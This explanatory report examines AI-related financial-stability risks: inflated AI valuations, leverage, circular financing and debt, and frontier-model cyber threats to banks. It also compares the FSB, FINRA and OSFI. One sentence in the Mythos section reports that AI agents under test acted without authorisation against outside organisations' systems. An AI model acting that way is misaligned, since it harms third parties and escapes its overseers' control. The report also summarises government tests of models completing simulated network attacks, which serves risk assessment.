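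Banks could also lose money if a hedge fund fails and the shares it holds sell for less than the loan. Bailey said at the same event that these markets ultimately depend on banks for liquidity, the ready money that lets investors trade. Such losses could also lead banks to tighten credit for other borrowers, a danger OSFI described in its April outlook.

### Cross-investment between AI companies

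Bailey's letter also warned of cross-investment, which the Bank calls circular financing.

A chipmaker might, for example, invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which then spends $8 billion of it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker records the $8 billion as revenue, but does not record its investment as a cost because it receives shares in return. Investors see fast-growing sales and may pay more for the chipmaker's shares, even though the chipmaker supplied the money for those sales.

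If the developer then fails to attract paying users, it stops buying chips, so the chipmaker loses up to $8 billion of sales. The chipmaker's $10 billion stake also loses value, perhaps all of it.

Nvidia, for example, both invests in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and makes chips that ChatGPT runs on. According to Sky News, Nvidia, Amazon and SoftBank backed OpenAI with billions of dollars in March 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion. At that valuation, a 1% stake was worth about $8.5 billion. If OpenAI's value halved, the owner of that stake would lose about $4.3 billion, and a supplier such as Nvidia could also lose sales.

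Circular financing, in which a supplier funds its customers' purchases, can be legitimate. Carmakers lend to people who buy their cars, and the arrangement works as long as the buyers can repay. Similarly, an AI developer that uses its chips to serve millions of paying customers creates real demand. But it is difficult to distinguish that demand from purchases that depend on the supplier's money. The ECB wrote that circular financing was making "intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

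Companies in the AI supply chain are also linked by ordinary spending. The Bank of England noted that the five largest hyperscalers provide revenue for chipmakers and data-centre builders, while developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rely on the computing capacity the hyperscalers build. If one hyperscaler cut its spending plans, investors might reasonably lower their forecasts for dozens of companies on the same day.

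### The debts of AI companies

Until recently, the big technology companies could pay for most of their investment from their own income. The Bank of England said this changed in 2025, when AI companies needed to invest more cash than they generated. In December 2025 analysts expected hyperscalers to invest less than $600 billion in 2028, but by July 2026 they expected more than $1 trillion.

Much of the extra money is borrowed. According to Bailey, hyperscalers issued more bonds in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The published totals for AI borrowing differ widely because they count different things:

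| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $240 billion | Barclays' forecast of the investment that hyperscalers would fund with investment-grade bonds in 2026 |
| More than $305 billion | The Bank of England's November estimate of hyperscalers' AI-related bonds in 2026 |
| About $450 billion | AI debt issued in 2026 by 1 October |
| More than $4 trillion | Hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments in November |

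Investment-grade bonds come from borrowers that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Dina (2026), in *‘Not everybody always wins’*, attributed the $450 billion figure to the Bank. That figure probably includes other borrowers and other types of loan. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gave the two November estimates and put the hyperscalers' bonds at around 8% of all investment-grade corporate issuance.

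Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, explained that the $4 trillion is not a loss and that it covers leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment as well as existing debt. For example, a hyperscaler that has agreed to rent a data centre for 15 years will spread its payments over that time, and may earn far more from the building than it pays in rent.

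But such commitments can hide risk. Often a separate company borrows the money to build a data centre, and the hyperscaler promises only to rent it. The loan then stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet, although the lenders depend on its rent. If the lease lets the hyperscaler leave after five years but the loan runs for 12, the lenders carry much of the risk that AI will fall short of expectations.

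Technology can also become outdated before the debt that financed it is repaid. The Bank of England found that most of this borrowing had paid for buildings and facilities, usually with debt lasting more than ten years. A building may become outdated sooner if it cannot power or cool the latest chips. Chips have short and uncertain lives, and JP Morgan estimated that buying them would take more than $2 trillion of funding over the next five years. The evidence on how fast they lose value is mixed, because shortages have kept older chips in demand.

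This borrowing matters because investors who want safety buy bonds. JP Morgan expected technology to overtake banks as the largest sector in US investment-grade debt by the end of 2026. A pension fund that holds bonds to balance its risky shares may find that both depend on the success of AI.

AI companies with weaker credit are also borrowing. In the first half of 2026, AI companies accounted for 41% of new US high-yield bonds, excluding those that replaced older debt. These bonds pay more interest because the borrower is more likely to default. Breeden said in July that lower expectations for AI earnings could affect debt markets as well as share prices, making credit harder to get across the economy.

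Some of the new money comes from issuing shares. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised just under $85 billion this way in the second quarter. This is safer for the financial system than borrowing, because a company never has to repay its shareholders.

### The falls of November 2026

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November describes how investors' expectations of AI companies' earnings had swung repeatedly since July. The largest falls came in November, more than two months after Bailey's letter.

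On 5 November the Nasdaq, a US index with many technology companies, fell by 5.52%, its biggest drop in 19 months. Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026) reported that Nvidia lost 9.26% that day, and the chipmakers AMD and Micron each lost more than 17%. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported that investors feared the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the US capacity planned for 2028.

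The worry spread to debt markets the same day. The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, rose to a record. Its shares fell by 12%, but the insurance cost is more informative about financial stability because it reflects the chance that lenders will not be repaid.

Losses were larger in the week ending 20 November, when the S&P 500 fell by 8.6% and the Nasdaq by 10%, according to BigGo Finance's *S&P 500 Plunges 8.6% in Worst Week Since 2025* (2026). The article cited concerns about data-centre spending, US limits on chip exports, and the SEC's scrutiny of Nvidia's accounting. The Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest companies on the exchange, had its worst week since March 2020, according to IANS's *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (2026).

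Leveraged funds lost the most. *SOXL Crashes 32% in Its Third-Worst Day Ever* (Phillips, 2026) described a fund that aims for three times the daily return of an index of chipmakers. The fund fell 32% on 20 November, which implies that the index fell almost 11%. By the formula above, the fund had to cut its exposure by about $640 million that day for every $1 billion it held that morning, assuming investors neither added nor withdrew money.

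SOXL ended the day 90% below its June record, while its index was down 43%. An investor who had bought the chip index in June with a loan for half the price would also have received a margin call, because a fall of more than a third triggers one on such a loan. But an investor who had borrowed half the price of an S&P 500 fund would easily have avoided a margin call, with equity of about 45% in the worst week. Forced selling by borrowers was therefore probably concentrated in chip shares and similar investments.

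South Korean retail investors had held about a third of SOXL, an American fund, so its losses fell heavily on South Korean households. South Korea's share index, which includes large chipmakers, dropped almost 8% in the same week. BigGo Finance reported that the government prepared its market stabilisation fund in response.

Morningstar reported that prices had partly recovered by 26 November, after companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in value the week before. The Bank of England still considered shares expensive on some measures after the falls, according to *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), a news report from Hong Kong's 信報財經新聞.

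The Bank concluded that hedge funds had made some recent market moves larger by cutting their borrowing, but that the effects on other markets had been limited. This fits Bailey's account of how leverage makes a fall worse, but the next stage he described, in which the damage spreads to lenders and government bonds, largely did not happen.

That conclusion may not fully cover the worst week. The Bank finished the main sections of its July report 11 days before publishing it. On a similar timetable, it would have written most of the November report before the sharp fall of 20 November. Losses at lenders can also take months to appear, because a company that can no longer borrow cheaply may not run out of cash until its next large repayment.

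### Would a fall become a crisis?

The small size of leveraged ETFs is a good reason to doubt that they could destabilise markets. The Bank of England's figure for them is $200 billion, a little over 1% of the roughly $15 trillion in US share ETFs without leverage.

But total size is a poor guide to the pressure these funds create. When prices fall, a leveraged fund has to sell that day, while an ordinary fund has to sell only if its investors withdraw money. The effect on prices depends on how much the leveraged fund sells compared with how much other investors are willing to buy of the same shares. Sales of $20 billion spread across the whole US market would be easy to absorb, but the same amount in a few chip companies could move prices a lot.

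Losses also limit how much leveraged ETFs can sell, because a fund that has lost 90% of its value has far less left to sell the next time prices fall. These funds can therefore make a bad day for chip shares worse, but they are unlikely to cause a crisis unless larger borrowers, such as hedge funds, contribute.

Many AI companies also make large profits, which makes the rise in their share prices different from a bubble in companies with no income. The Bank attributed part of the rise to good earnings news, and most hyperscalers have little debt for their size and very high credit ratings.

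Profits protect lenders better than they protect shareholders. If a company earns $10 billion a year and investors pay 40 times its earnings, its shares are worth $400 billion. If investors become more cautious and pay only 20 times, the shares lose half their value even though the company's earnings haven't changed. The company can still pay its debts, so its lenders are safe. A similar fall may have happened in November, when analysts blamed a reassessment of risk rather than collapsing earnings, according to BigGo Finance.

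This protection has weakened because the hyperscalers have less cash left over each year after paying for their investments and increasingly rely on being able to borrow more. Smaller companies that rent out computers or build data centres have much less to fall back on.

BigGo Finance also noted that the S&P 500 has typically rebounded sharply after weekly falls of 5% or more. This is encouraging for investors who can wait, but those whose brokers have already sold their shares don't benefit from the recovery. The average of past rebounds also does little to help investors identify when the market won't rebound.

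The best evidence that a fall in share prices need not become a crisis is a test in the Bank's July report. Staff considered a scenario in which US shares fell 45% over six quarters and companies' borrowing costs rose sharply. In this scenario, UK output fell by 2.2 percentage points, which would be a serious recession for many households and businesses. But the damage was within the range of earlier stress tests that UK banks had passed. The Bank judged that a fall in shares alone would be unlikely to threaten UK financial stability directly.

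In this test, higher borrowing costs for companies caused about half of the lost output, and the fall in shares caused about 36%. This supports Breeden's concern about debt. A 45% fall in shares would do much less harm than the test estimated if credit markets stayed calm, while a smaller fall could do more if it frightened lenders.

The test covers the UK, whose own share indexes contain relatively few AI companies, so it is weaker evidence about the US, where households and funds own far more AI shares, or about South Korea. It also assumed that US and UK government bond markets would keep working well. The Bank acknowledged that the consequences could be more serious if they did not. By November, government bond yields in several advanced economies were near their highest in almost two decades, and hedge funds that cut their borrowing had helped push up yields in France.

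## How could frontier AI raise cyber risk across the financial system?

A cyber attack could stop a bank whose loans are all sound by disrupting the computers it uses to make payments, keep records and settle trades. A fall in AI shares, by contrast, would affect banks through losses and forced sales. Bailey wrote in August that frontier AI might change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk. That means attackers could find flaws faster, try more targets at once and pay less for each attempt.

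In an International Monetary Fund note, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argued that the main danger to financial stability comes from familiar attacks happening faster and hitting many institutions that share the same technology.

### Speed

Banks used to have some time to react to a new software flaw. A researcher who finds one usually tells the software's maker before the public, and for serious flaws this private period often lasts as long as 90 days. Even after publication, attackers needed more time to turn the description into a working attack on a particular bank. Frontier models can reportedly shorten this whole process to well under a day, according to *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) by the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors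 risks to the EU's financial system.

A patch can also help attackers, because it shows them which part of the software was weak. Suppose a software maker releases a patch at 9am on Monday, an attacker uses a frontier model to build a working attack by 5pm, and a bank finishes testing the patch on Wednesday morning. The bank is open to attack for more than a day, even though its staff did nothing wrong.

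Intruders are also moving faster inside networks. Adrian and colleagues cited a report by the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, which found that the average time attackers took to move from the first computer they compromised to another fell by 65% in a year, to 29 minutes. A security team that takes an hour to look at an alert would usually be too late. The average covers all intruders, so it does not isolate the effect of AI, and it comes from a company that sells defences against such attacks.

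### Scale

Many banks run the same operating systems and the same open-source software, which anyone may use and inspect. A flaw in one of these programs is therefore present at every bank that runs it.

Adrian and colleagues report that, in Anthropic's own testing, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and web browser that the software's makers did not know about. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and had gone undetected through more than a million automated tests. Banks therefore cannot assume that old, heavily tested software is safe from a model that searches for flaws differently.

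*A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, counted the critical software flaws that researchers and companies reported each day. The average rose from about seven in 2018–21 to ten in 2022–25, and then to almost 20 in the seven weeks after 1 April 2026. Aldasoro and colleagues warned that the count also depends on how much software exists and how many people are looking for flaws. A higher count can even be good news, because people can fix flaws they know about.

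The more security flaws a bank has to deal with, the harder it is to decide which to fix first. A bank with enough staff to deal with 20 urgent flaws a week will fall behind if it receives 60. It may put off the less serious ones, but an attacker can sometimes combine several minor flaws into a dangerous attack.

A shortage of skilled labour also used to limit the number of attacks. A criminal group with five good hackers might work on five banks at a time, whereas a group with a capable model could run hundreds of attempts in parallel. The ESRB noted that financial stability has relied on successful attacks being rare and seldom simultaneous.

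### The cost of each attempt

Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. At mid-2026 prices, that would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview and about a fifth as much with other frontier models. With the cheapest models, it could cost as little as $50 to $100.

These prices are per attempt, and many attempts fail. In the UK government's tests of Mythos in April, the model completed a simulated attack on a company in three of ten tries. At that rate, each success would cost roughly $17,000 to $33,000. The testers estimated that a person would need 20 hours for the same attack, which would cost $4,000 for an expert paid $200 an hour. Mythos was therefore not clearly cheaper than a skilled human in April. An attacker's main gain was not having to find such an expert, or a hundred of them for a hundred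 attacks. The low prices of the cheapest models would not help an attacker if those models could not finish the attack.

Defenders also face higher costs because they must protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) relays Drew Breunig's view that defenders must spend more on finding flaws in a system than attackers will spend on exploiting them. Large banks can do this more easily. A security programme costing $2 million a year is trivial for a bank that earns $5 billion but a heavy burden for one that earns $10 million.

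### Why a rushed patch can cause an outage

A patch changes code that other programs depend on. For example, a patch to a bank's database might change how it stores dates, and the payment program that reads those dates might then reject every transaction. The bank can usually catch this by testing the patch on a copy of its systems or installing it on a few machines first. Both precautions take time, and the bank has less time for them when attackers move faster.

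More frequent patching raises the risk of a serious outage even if each patch is as reliable as before. Suppose one patch in 1,000 causes such an outage. A bank that installs 50 patches a year has about a 5% chance of at least one. With 500 patches, the chance is 39%. If hurried testing also doubles the failure rate to one in 500, the chance rises to 63%.

A bank has to choose between patching quickly, which could break its own systems, and waiting, which leaves it at greater risk of an attack. Bailey and OSFI both warned about hasty patching for this reason.

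### The outage of July 2024

The best-known example of a faulty update is the one CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July 2024 for Falcon, a security program that many companies run on Windows computers. A defect in the update, which involved neither AI nor an attacker, made the computers crash.

The 2024 IT outage affected about 8.5 million devices and disrupted banks, payment terminals, cash machines, airlines and hospitals, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global IT outage* (2024). TABInsights' *Recent outages highlight urgent need for technology risk and resilience management* lists at least five major banks in the Philippines and ten banks and finance companies in India among those affected. The outage also disrupted the Singapore Exchange's post-trade system, which completes trades after buyers and sellers have agreed on them.

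The World Economic Forum's first account put the cost of the CrowdStrike outage above $1 billion. A year later, Euronews (2025) put the cost to CrowdStrike's customers at about $10 billion.

However, the financial system kept working. In *CrowdStrike outage*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms' conduct, reported "minimal consumer harm" and found no sector more affected than the others. Within three days, CrowdStrike reported that a significant number of the devices were working again.

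The outage is good evidence of how quickly one supplier's mistake can spread, but weaker evidence of how long an attack would last, because nobody was trying to make it worse. An attacker with the same access could have chosen the last working day of the month, when many people are paid, and destroyed data as well as crashing computers.

### Ten banks and one provider

A simple calculation shows why shared providers matter so much. Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of an outage on a given day, and an outage at one bank has no effect on the others. The chance that exactly k banks are down is:

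C(10, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(10 − k)

Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k banks out of ten. There are 252 ways to choose five, so the chance that exactly five are down is about 2.4 in 100 million. Adding the chances for six to ten banks barely changes the result.

Now suppose all ten banks depend on one provider, which has a 1% chance of failing. If it fails, all ten banks stop. The chance that five or more are down together is now at least 1%, more than 400,000 times as high as before.

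| Arrangement | Chance that five or more of the ten banks are down together |
|---|---|
| Independent banks, each with a 1% chance of an outage | About 2 in 100 million |
| Independent banks, each with a 2% chance | About 7 in 10 million |
| One shared provider with a 1% chance of failure | At least 1 in 100 |
| One shared provider with a 0.1% chance | At least 1 in 1,000 |
| One shared provider with a 1% chance, and separate backups that each fail 10% of the time | About 2 in 100,000 |

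The last row counts only outages that begin at the provider.

A single bank may not notice the problem, because its own chance of an outage is about 1% whether it runs its own systems or uses the shared provider. It therefore has little reason to pay for a different provider. The danger is visible only across all ten banks together, which is a good argument for supervisors to examine them as a group.

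Using a large provider can still be sensible. A big cloud company may have much better security than a small bank could afford, and if it fails only 0.1% of the time, each bank's own risk falls by 90%. But the chance of a joint outage remains far higher than if the banks failed independently. Backups reduce that chance a great deal if they are separate, but a second cloud service that runs the same faulty software may fail at the same time as the first.

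Frontier AI could make it less common for cyber incidents at different banks to be independent of each other. Ten banks with ten different providers may all use the same open-source program, and an attacker who finds a flaw in it can try to attack all ten on the same day. A shared provider is also an attractive target because one successful attack can disrupt many banks.

The FSB speech *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world* describes a real provider failure. A disruption linked to a Google Cloud failure in London affected card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at the financial technology company Revolut, as well as services at several other institutions.

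### From an outage to a financial crisis

Most outages are a nuisance, but an outage threatens financial stability when institutions can no longer pay one another or when people lose confidence in banks that are still working.

Suppose Bank A owes Bank B $1 billion by 4pm, and Bank B plans to use the money to pay Bank C. If a cyberattack stops the first payment, Bank B must borrow $1 billion at short notice or pay Bank C late. If many banks are in this position on the same afternoon, there may not be enough cash available for all of them to borrow what they need.

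The ESRB was particularly worried about payment, clearing and settlement systems because they are hard to replace. Clearing works out what each party to a trade owes, and settlement completes the exchange. A customer whose bank is down can pay with another bank's card, but banks may have no substitute for the system that carries their largest payments.

Cyberattacks can make people lose confidence in banks even when the damage is small. If three banks are attacked in a week, customers of a fourth may move their savings as a precaution. A bank that has lent those savings out for terms of several years cannot return them all at once.

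### What Claude Mythos Preview did in tests

The strongest public evidence about Mythos comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners. AISI published its test results six days later.

The AI Security Institute used two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

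The second kind is closer to a real attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network, and an attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence to take it over. Mythos was the first model to finish. It succeeded in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Completing a chain of steps matters more for banks than solving separate puzzles, because an attacker who gets past a bank's outer defences still has to reach the payment system.

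Mythos did not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents the kind of equipment that runs industrial plants. Within weeks, a newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten, Shah (2026) reported in May in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

The main limitation is that nobody was defending the simulated networks. They lacked security tools that real companies often have, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A large bank should be well defended, but some of its suppliers may be small and weakly defended.

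OpenAI released a comparable model, GPT-5.5, within weeks of Mythos. Aldasoro and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert tasks and that Mythos scored 68.6%, slightly below AISI's figure for it. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Both models were well ahead of even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, although it was unclear whether this was a lasting acceleration or a single jump.

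The April results are now a low estimate of what frontier models can do. In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Over the summer, AI agents that developers and AISI were testing acted without authorisation against outside organisations' systems.

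### Warnings to the banks

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to the Treasury. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that the officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions.

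The heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended, according to OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic's Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks*. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. Most public information about the meeting comes from unnamed sources, but Kevin Hassett, the White House's national economic adviser, confirmed on television that it took place. He said the bankers were already in Washington for other meetings, so this one was probably easier to arrange than the word "summoned" suggests.

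The meeting shows that senior officials considered the risk serious enough to raise with chief executives in person, but it is not evidence that anyone had used Mythos to attack a bank.

In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies similarly warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). These companies know the technology well, but some of them also sell the models and security services that worried customers would buy.

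### Weaknesses in cryptography

In December the concern spread from software to the mathematics behind cryptography, which keeps data private and proves who sent a message. Banks use cryptography to hide card details from eavesdroppers and to check that a payment instruction came from the customer. An attacker who could forge that proof might get a bank to send money without breaking into its computers.

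On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods.

According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Post-quantum cryptography should resist attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers. Both companies now plan to move their systems to it by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

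A weakness in a common algorithm can affect more firms than a flaw in one company's software, because it can affect every product that uses the algorithm, even if the programmers made no mistakes. Ten banks with ten different suppliers could all be vulnerable to the same weakness.

It is also hard to fix quickly, because both ends of a connection must understand the new method. A bank cannot change how it signs its payment messages until the banks that receive them can check the new signatures. Replacing so much software in a hurry could also cause outages, as any rushed patch can.

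The banks' actual exposure is unclear because the companies named no algorithm, and the US government's warnings on 2 December did not clarify it. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reported that three federal bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency, wrote in a separate notice of "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both could be true if the weaknesses are serious but hard to exploit. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the week's conflicting warnings had rattled markets, so the discovery of a flaw can unsettle investors before anyone exploits it.

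An earlier sign came in July, when Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to improve attacks on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data with a single shared key, and on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Neither result affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). But the HAWK result is a reason for banks to adopt the approved post-quantum standards rather than just any scheme described as post-quantum.

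### The case for the defenders

The same models can help banks and software makers find flaws before criminals do. After the announcement of Mythos Preview, security fixes to the Firefox web browser rose sixfold in a month, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. Banks can also use AI to cut off infected computers and decide which systems to restore first.

One advantage of sharing software is that a single thorough search for flaws can protect every bank that uses it. If 100 banks use the same program, they could split the cost of a search that none would want to pay for alone. Aldasoro and colleagues made a related argument for coordinated searches. A company that finds a flaw in shared code gets only part of the benefit, so it is likely to search too little.

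Developers have also tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic shared Mythos with selected organisations through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI set up a similar programme called Daybreak. In September, OpenAI initially limited Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. For example, if a model finds a flaw in a bank's software in April and criminals get a comparable model in October, the bank has six months to fix it.

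The head start may be much shorter than that, since only weeks separated Mythos from GPT-5.5. Restrictions can also shut out defenders. The ESRB wrote in July that Anthropic had suspended access to Glasswing's models because of US export controls, and warned that European institutions could not count on early access to future models.

After a flaw is found, someone has to write a patch, and a bank can do little about a flaw in a program it bought until the supplier acts. Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reported on 3 December that European authorities had been urged to act on big technology companies' poor patching. Until a patch arrives, the bank has to rely on measures like those OSFI suggested, such as dividing its network into sections.

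The ESRB expected attackers to have the advantage in the short to medium term and defenders to benefit more in the long run. This is reasonable because an attacker can use a new model the day it appears, while a bank has to test its changes and may depend on systems that are decades old. But the evidence is limited, because the Firefox figures count repairs rather than prevented attacks, and the ESRB acknowledged that there was little data on how frontier models perform in the real world.

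### Has AI caused a system-wide disruption?

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have traced a system-wide financial disruption to AI. The ESRB's note describes hypothetical scenarios in which small banks and cryptocurrency firms fail after AI-enabled attacks. Martin reported that, as of September, attackers had not widely exploited the newly disclosed flaws.

Operational failures can spill over into important markets even when AI is not involved. Adrian and colleagues pointed to two recent examples, a technical problem in the Bank of England's payment system in 2023 and an outage of the euro area's TARGET services in February 2025.

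AI may have played a part in smaller attacks that nobody has linked to it. Criminals do not report which tools they use, and a bank that finds an intruder may learn which flaw let them in but not whether AI helped find it. An attack that stopped payments at many banks would be hard to miss, but investigators might still need months to work out whether the attackers had used AI.

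## How do the three bodies' concerns compare, and why do they differ?

Bailey warned the G20 about both AI share prices and cyber attacks, but only cyber attacks are prominent in what FINRA and OSFI have written about AI. The table covers each body's main publications between September 2024 and October 2026. "No" means the matter is missing from those publications, though officials may have raised it elsewhere.

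| Concern | FSB | FINRA | OSFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI valuations | Yes: chair's letter, August 2026 | No | In passing: risk outlook, April 2026 |
| Retail leverage | Yes, including leveraged ETFs: chair's letter, August 2026 | Yes, but with no link to AI: notice on margin rules, 2026 | No |
| Other leverage | Yes: chair's letter, August 2026 | Only in brokers' own finances: annual report, December 2025 | Yes, mainly hedge funds and private capital firms: risk outlook, April 2026 |
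| Cyber risk | Yes: chair's letter, August 2026 | Yes: annual report, December 2025 | Yes: frontier AI bulletin, April 2026; autumn update, October 2026 |
| Third-party concentration | Yes: chair's letter, August 2026 | Yes: annual report, December 2025 | Yes: bulletins, April and July 2026 |
| Firms' own use of AI | Yes: sound practices, June (draft) and October 2026 | Yes: annual report, December 2025 | Yes: report with FCAC, September 2024; bulletin, July 2026 |
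| Release of AI models | Yes: chair's letter, August 2026 | No | No |

### Where the concerns overlap

OSFI and Bailey agree most closely on cyber risk. Both expected more software flaws and less time to fix them, warned that hasty patches can cause outages, and wanted institutions to prepare for attacks that hit many of them at once. ABA Banking Journal's *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (2026) opened with Bailey's advice on vulnerabilities and patching. OSFI had given Canadian banks much the same advice four months earlier.

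This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. OSFI and the FSB were both reacting to the same new models, especially Claude Mythos. OSFI also belongs to the FSB, so its officials may have influenced the FSB's view before Bailey wrote his letter.

FINRA shares the concern about suppliers. PYMNTS's *FINRA Flags Gaps in Oversight as Gen AI Expands Across Financial Operations* reported that many brokers were using AI built into suppliers' products, often without knowing in detail how those tools handled their data. OSFI raised a similar problem in July when it asked institutions to make suppliers disclose their use of AI. Both bodies also advised limiting what AI agents can access, recording what they do and having a person approve important actions.

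FINRA's other cyber concerns are more everyday. They include fraudulent text messages and QR codes that lead to malicious websites, according to InvestmentNews. Such a scam can empty a customer's account but is very unlikely to stop a payment system.

All three bodies have also given advice on firms' own use of AI. The FSB did so in its sound practices, which it put out for consultation "amid growing concerns" about the cyber security implications of advanced AI (Naeem, Buehlmann and colleagues, 2026, *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*).

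Only the FSB treated AI share prices as a danger to the financial system, asked governments to act on the release of models, and connected investors' leverage with optimism about AI. In its summary of the letter, the FSB described leverage as interacting with "AI-related optimism" as well as with high valuations. OSFI wrote in April that doubts about technology companies' debt-funded AI investments had unsettled markets. But neither OSFI, in its warnings about hedge funds, nor FINRA, in its rules on margin loans, suggested that enthusiasm for AI was making investors' borrowing more dangerous.

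### How much force each text has

Bailey's letter has the widest scope and the least legal force, because a finance minister can ignore it without breaking any rule. But its readers can propose laws and change budgets, which a bank's compliance officer cannot.

FINRA's report creates no new duties either, but the rules it describes are binding. Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* quotes FINRA's reminder that its rules and the securities laws "continue to apply" when firms use generative AI. The report's suggestions may influence firms that want to avoid trouble with examiners. A week after the release, InvestmentNews' *What wealth firms should take away from FINRA's new Gen AI focus* (2025) said the guidance pressed firms to formalise how they review AI.

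OSFI's bulletins are voluntary, but OSFI can use the guidelines behind them to press an institution to improve.

Suppose attackers exploit a software flaw at a bank in Toronto and a broker in New York. If the bank left the flaw open for two months after a patch came out, OSFI could use its technology guideline to demand faster patching. FINRA could discipline the broker if the firm had no reasonable system for protecting customers' accounts. As chair of the FSB, Bailey could only ask the two countries' authorities to act.

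### Why the concerns differ

The three bodies' concerns differ largely because their mandates do. If chipmakers' shares fell 40% in a month, FINRA would want to know whether brokers had handled margin calls properly and explained the risks of leveraged funds to customers. OSFI would check whether Canadian banks had lent too much to hedge funds that owned the shares. The FSB would look at whether forced sales in one country were pushing down prices in others.

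OSFI, for example, treats household borrowing as a possible danger to the financial system, but it concentrates on mortgages, which are a large part of Canadian banks' lending. Since 2025 it has limited the share of a lender's new uninsured mortgages that can exceed 4.5 times the borrower's income. In its April outlook, OSFI wrote that these limits guard against high household leverage and reduce systemic risk. If a Canadian investor borrows from a broker to buy AI shares, CIRO is the more relevant regulator.

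None of the three bodies has power over the release of AI models. Bailey could raise the issue because he was writing to ministers, who can take it to colleagues responsible for technology. A similar request from FINRA to its member firms would have made little sense, because brokers do not decide when Anthropic or OpenAI releases a model.

FSB membership also matters, because OSFI is a member and FINRA is not. OSFI sits on the FSB with Canada's finance department and the Bank of Canada, and it can directly apply at home the positions it helps to form. For example, it plans a new guideline on credit risk that will follow sound practices from the FSB and the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks. Canadian supervisors can then judge banks against practices that are voluntary internationally. The US members are the Treasury, the Federal Reserve Board and the SEC, and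 FINRA is connected to the FSB through the SEC.

Mandates do not fully explain the differences. FINRA could not have discussed Mythos because it released its report in December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced the model. CIRO's later alert on frontier AI suggests that FINRA's mandate would also have allowed such an alert. OSFI's legal aims include monitoring events across the whole system, so OSFI could have written more about AI share prices.

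### Who assesses the whole market?

In the United States, the Federal Reserve assesses share prices and leverage across the financial system and publishes its findings twice a year. It also works with other agencies through the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the heads of the main financial regulators. The Treasury Secretary chairs the Council.

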